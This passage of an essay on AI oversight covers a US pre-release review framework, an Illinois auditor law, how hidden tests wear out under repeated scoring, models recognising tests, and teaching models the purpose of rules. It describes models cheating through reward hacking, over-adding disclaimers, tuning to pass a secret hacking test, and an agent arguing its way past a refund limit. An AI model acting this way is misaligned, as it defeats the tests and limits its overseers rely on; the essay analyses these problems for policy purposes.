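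Unlike Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, the government acted quickly, within three days of the release, but its evidence seems to have been thin. A supervisor willing to act quickly also needs a quick way to check whether the evidence is good.

The episode probably also gave the government's requests more weight, because a company can't easily turn down an agency that has just taken a competitor's product off the market. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. It received approval for a broad launch in July, according to press reports cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, an advocacy group critical of the administration, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. However, OpenAI was already discussing its plans with the government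 and might have agreed to the limited release anyway.

### Secret questions and secret rules

The administration showed a draft of the framework to several companies in August and had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Most of the others were messages telling AI companies which partners could get early access to a model.

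The questions in a hacking test are worth keeping secret because a developer that knew them could prepare its model for them. There is much less reason to hide which models the framework covers, what a developer must do, or how it can challenge a decision. A developer needs this information to comply, and it doesn't help the developer cheat on the test.

Secret rules also make favoritism hard for the public to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a company's model while a competitor releases its own. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened.

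Several critics would keep the power to block a release but put it in a public law. Anthropic supports such a power if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from a group of senators, also calls for a public framework set by statute. The Center for American Progress would make any restriction temporary and let courts review it.

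A law would still need some way to judge how serious a problem is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate methods of getting around a model's safeguards. Each method would be scored on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would presumably score low on added ability, if other models could do the same things. Such a scale would have made the June decision easier to explain and to challenge. But the companies are writing a risk measure for their own products, so a regulator should be free to depart from it.

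### Auditors in Illinois

An Illinois law passed in 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A developer qualifies as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

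Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether a developer complies with the Illinois law's requirements for safety frameworks. Like California's law, the Illinois law leaves much of the framework's content to the developer. An auditor can therefore probably establish whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. This would still be useful, because an auditor with access to the records should be able to catch a company that runs its safety tests only after releasing a model.

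Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue. The audit will probably influence developers more through what it reveals than through fines.

The auditor's incentives are a weakness because the developer chooses the auditor, much as issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had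 others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could try something similar, although emissions are much easier to recheck than an AI developer's safety practices.

### Why hidden tests work, and how they wear out

Suppose a model mishandles 10% of all requests of some kind, and a public test contains 200 such requests. The model fails about 20 of them. The developer can train it on those 20 until its failure rate on the test is zero. If the model has learned nothing more general, it still mishandles nearly 10% of such requests from users. A second test with 200 unpublished requests would reveal this, because the model would again fail about 20.

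A hidden test makes it harder for an AI system to look safe without being safe. The developer can still improve the system's score, but only with changes that also work on requests the developer hasn't seen.

This protection weakens every time the developer learns a score, even if the questions stay secret. Take a hidden test of 400 yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits random answers and learns only the total score. If a set of answers scores above 50%, this person keeps it. If it scores below 50%, reversing every answer gives a set that scores above 50%. After many attempts, the person combines the sets by taking the majority answer to each question:

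| Random sets submitted | Expected score on the hidden test | Expected score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 50% |
| 200 | 71% | 50% |
| 800 | 87% | 50% |

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). An honest developer who tries many changes and keeps those that raise the score will get some of the same effect without meaning to. Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a new score only when it clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Testers can also limit the number of attempts, report only a pass or a fail, and replace the questions regularly.

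In practice, tests may wear out more slowly than the table suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new version of an image-recognition test that researchers had used for years. Every model scored lower on the new version, but the best models on the old version were generally still the best. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images, not years of tuning. But the researchers who had used the old test were competing for prestige. A developer that could avoid a costly delay by passing a test would have more reason to tune its model to that test.

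The NSA's classified test could be vulnerable to this. Under the executive order, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. A developer that could ask as often as it liked could adjust its model until the answer was no. It might make the model worse at hacking, which would improve safety, or worse only at the kinds of task in the test. The government could prevent much of this by limiting each model to one or two attempts.

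Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the system can recognize that it is taking a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts with the backing of some 30 governments, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A good result therefore shows only how the model behaves in tests, and writing new questions may not fix that. A bad result is still informative, because the model misbehaved even if it recognized the test.

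Testers therefore also need evidence from ordinary use, such as incident reports and records of what agents did. But this evidence arrives only after some people have started using the model, so it can't replace testing before release.

### Teaching a model what a rule is for

Supervisors, auditors and testers judge an AI system from outside. A developer can also try to give the system some judgment of its own by training it on both the wording of a rule and the reasons for it.

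Suppose a company tells its customer-service agent to get a manager's approval for any refund above $100. A customer with a doubtful claim for $250 asks for three refunds of $90, $90 and $70. The wording of the rule allows this. An agent that understands the company wants a person to look at large claims would still ask the manager.

Anthropic takes this approach in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Most of the document explains what the company wants and why, but a short list covers things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons that could kill many people. Anthropic worries that a narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people. Anthropic also acknowledges that fixed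 rules are more predictable and harder for a manipulative user to argue away. OpenAI also explains many of its rules in its equivalent document, the Model Spec, and asks models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter.

Some evidence suggests that a model's understanding of an instruction affects what it learns. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and then behaved badly in unrelated situations too. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, the model cheated just as much, but its bad behavior elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Training rewarded the same kind of behavior in both cases, so the difference seems to have come from what the model took that behavior to mean.

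That experiment doesn't compare reasons with lists of rules, but an older one comes closer. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models using feedback based on a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalized from it quite well and expressed no interest in things like gaining power, even though the principle doesn't mention them. But more detailed principles gave better control over particular kinds of harm. On this evidence, purposes are a useful addition to specific rules, but replacing the rules with them would be premature.

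The main difficulty is that a model learns the purpose of a rule from the same imperfect signals as everything else. A person, or more often another AI model, scores whether an answer serves the purpose, and training favors answers that the scorer likes. For example, one model learned from Anthropic's reward for honesty to add too many disclaimers. Scorers also sometimes disagree with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, and found only moderate agreement. Liu and colleagues' trained model missed most of its own exploits, especially those that relied on unclear procedures or interacting rules, where a sense of purpose would be most useful.

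A model that reasons about the purpose of a rule can also find reasons to ignore it. The refund agent might decide that its $2,000 daily limit exists to stop fraud and therefore doesn't apply to a customer it judges honest, and a fraudster would encourage that reasoning.

One answer is to let the model use its judgment to make a rule stricter but never looser, which is mostly how supervisors use their discretion over bank capital. The agent could then refer the three small refunds to a manager, but it could not exceed the daily limit however good the reason seemed. It would sometimes turn away an honest customer needlessly, and if Anthropic's worry about narrow rules is right, it might learn something bad from doing so. These drawbacks are easier to accept for a few limits on serious or irreversible actions than for every instruction the agent receives.
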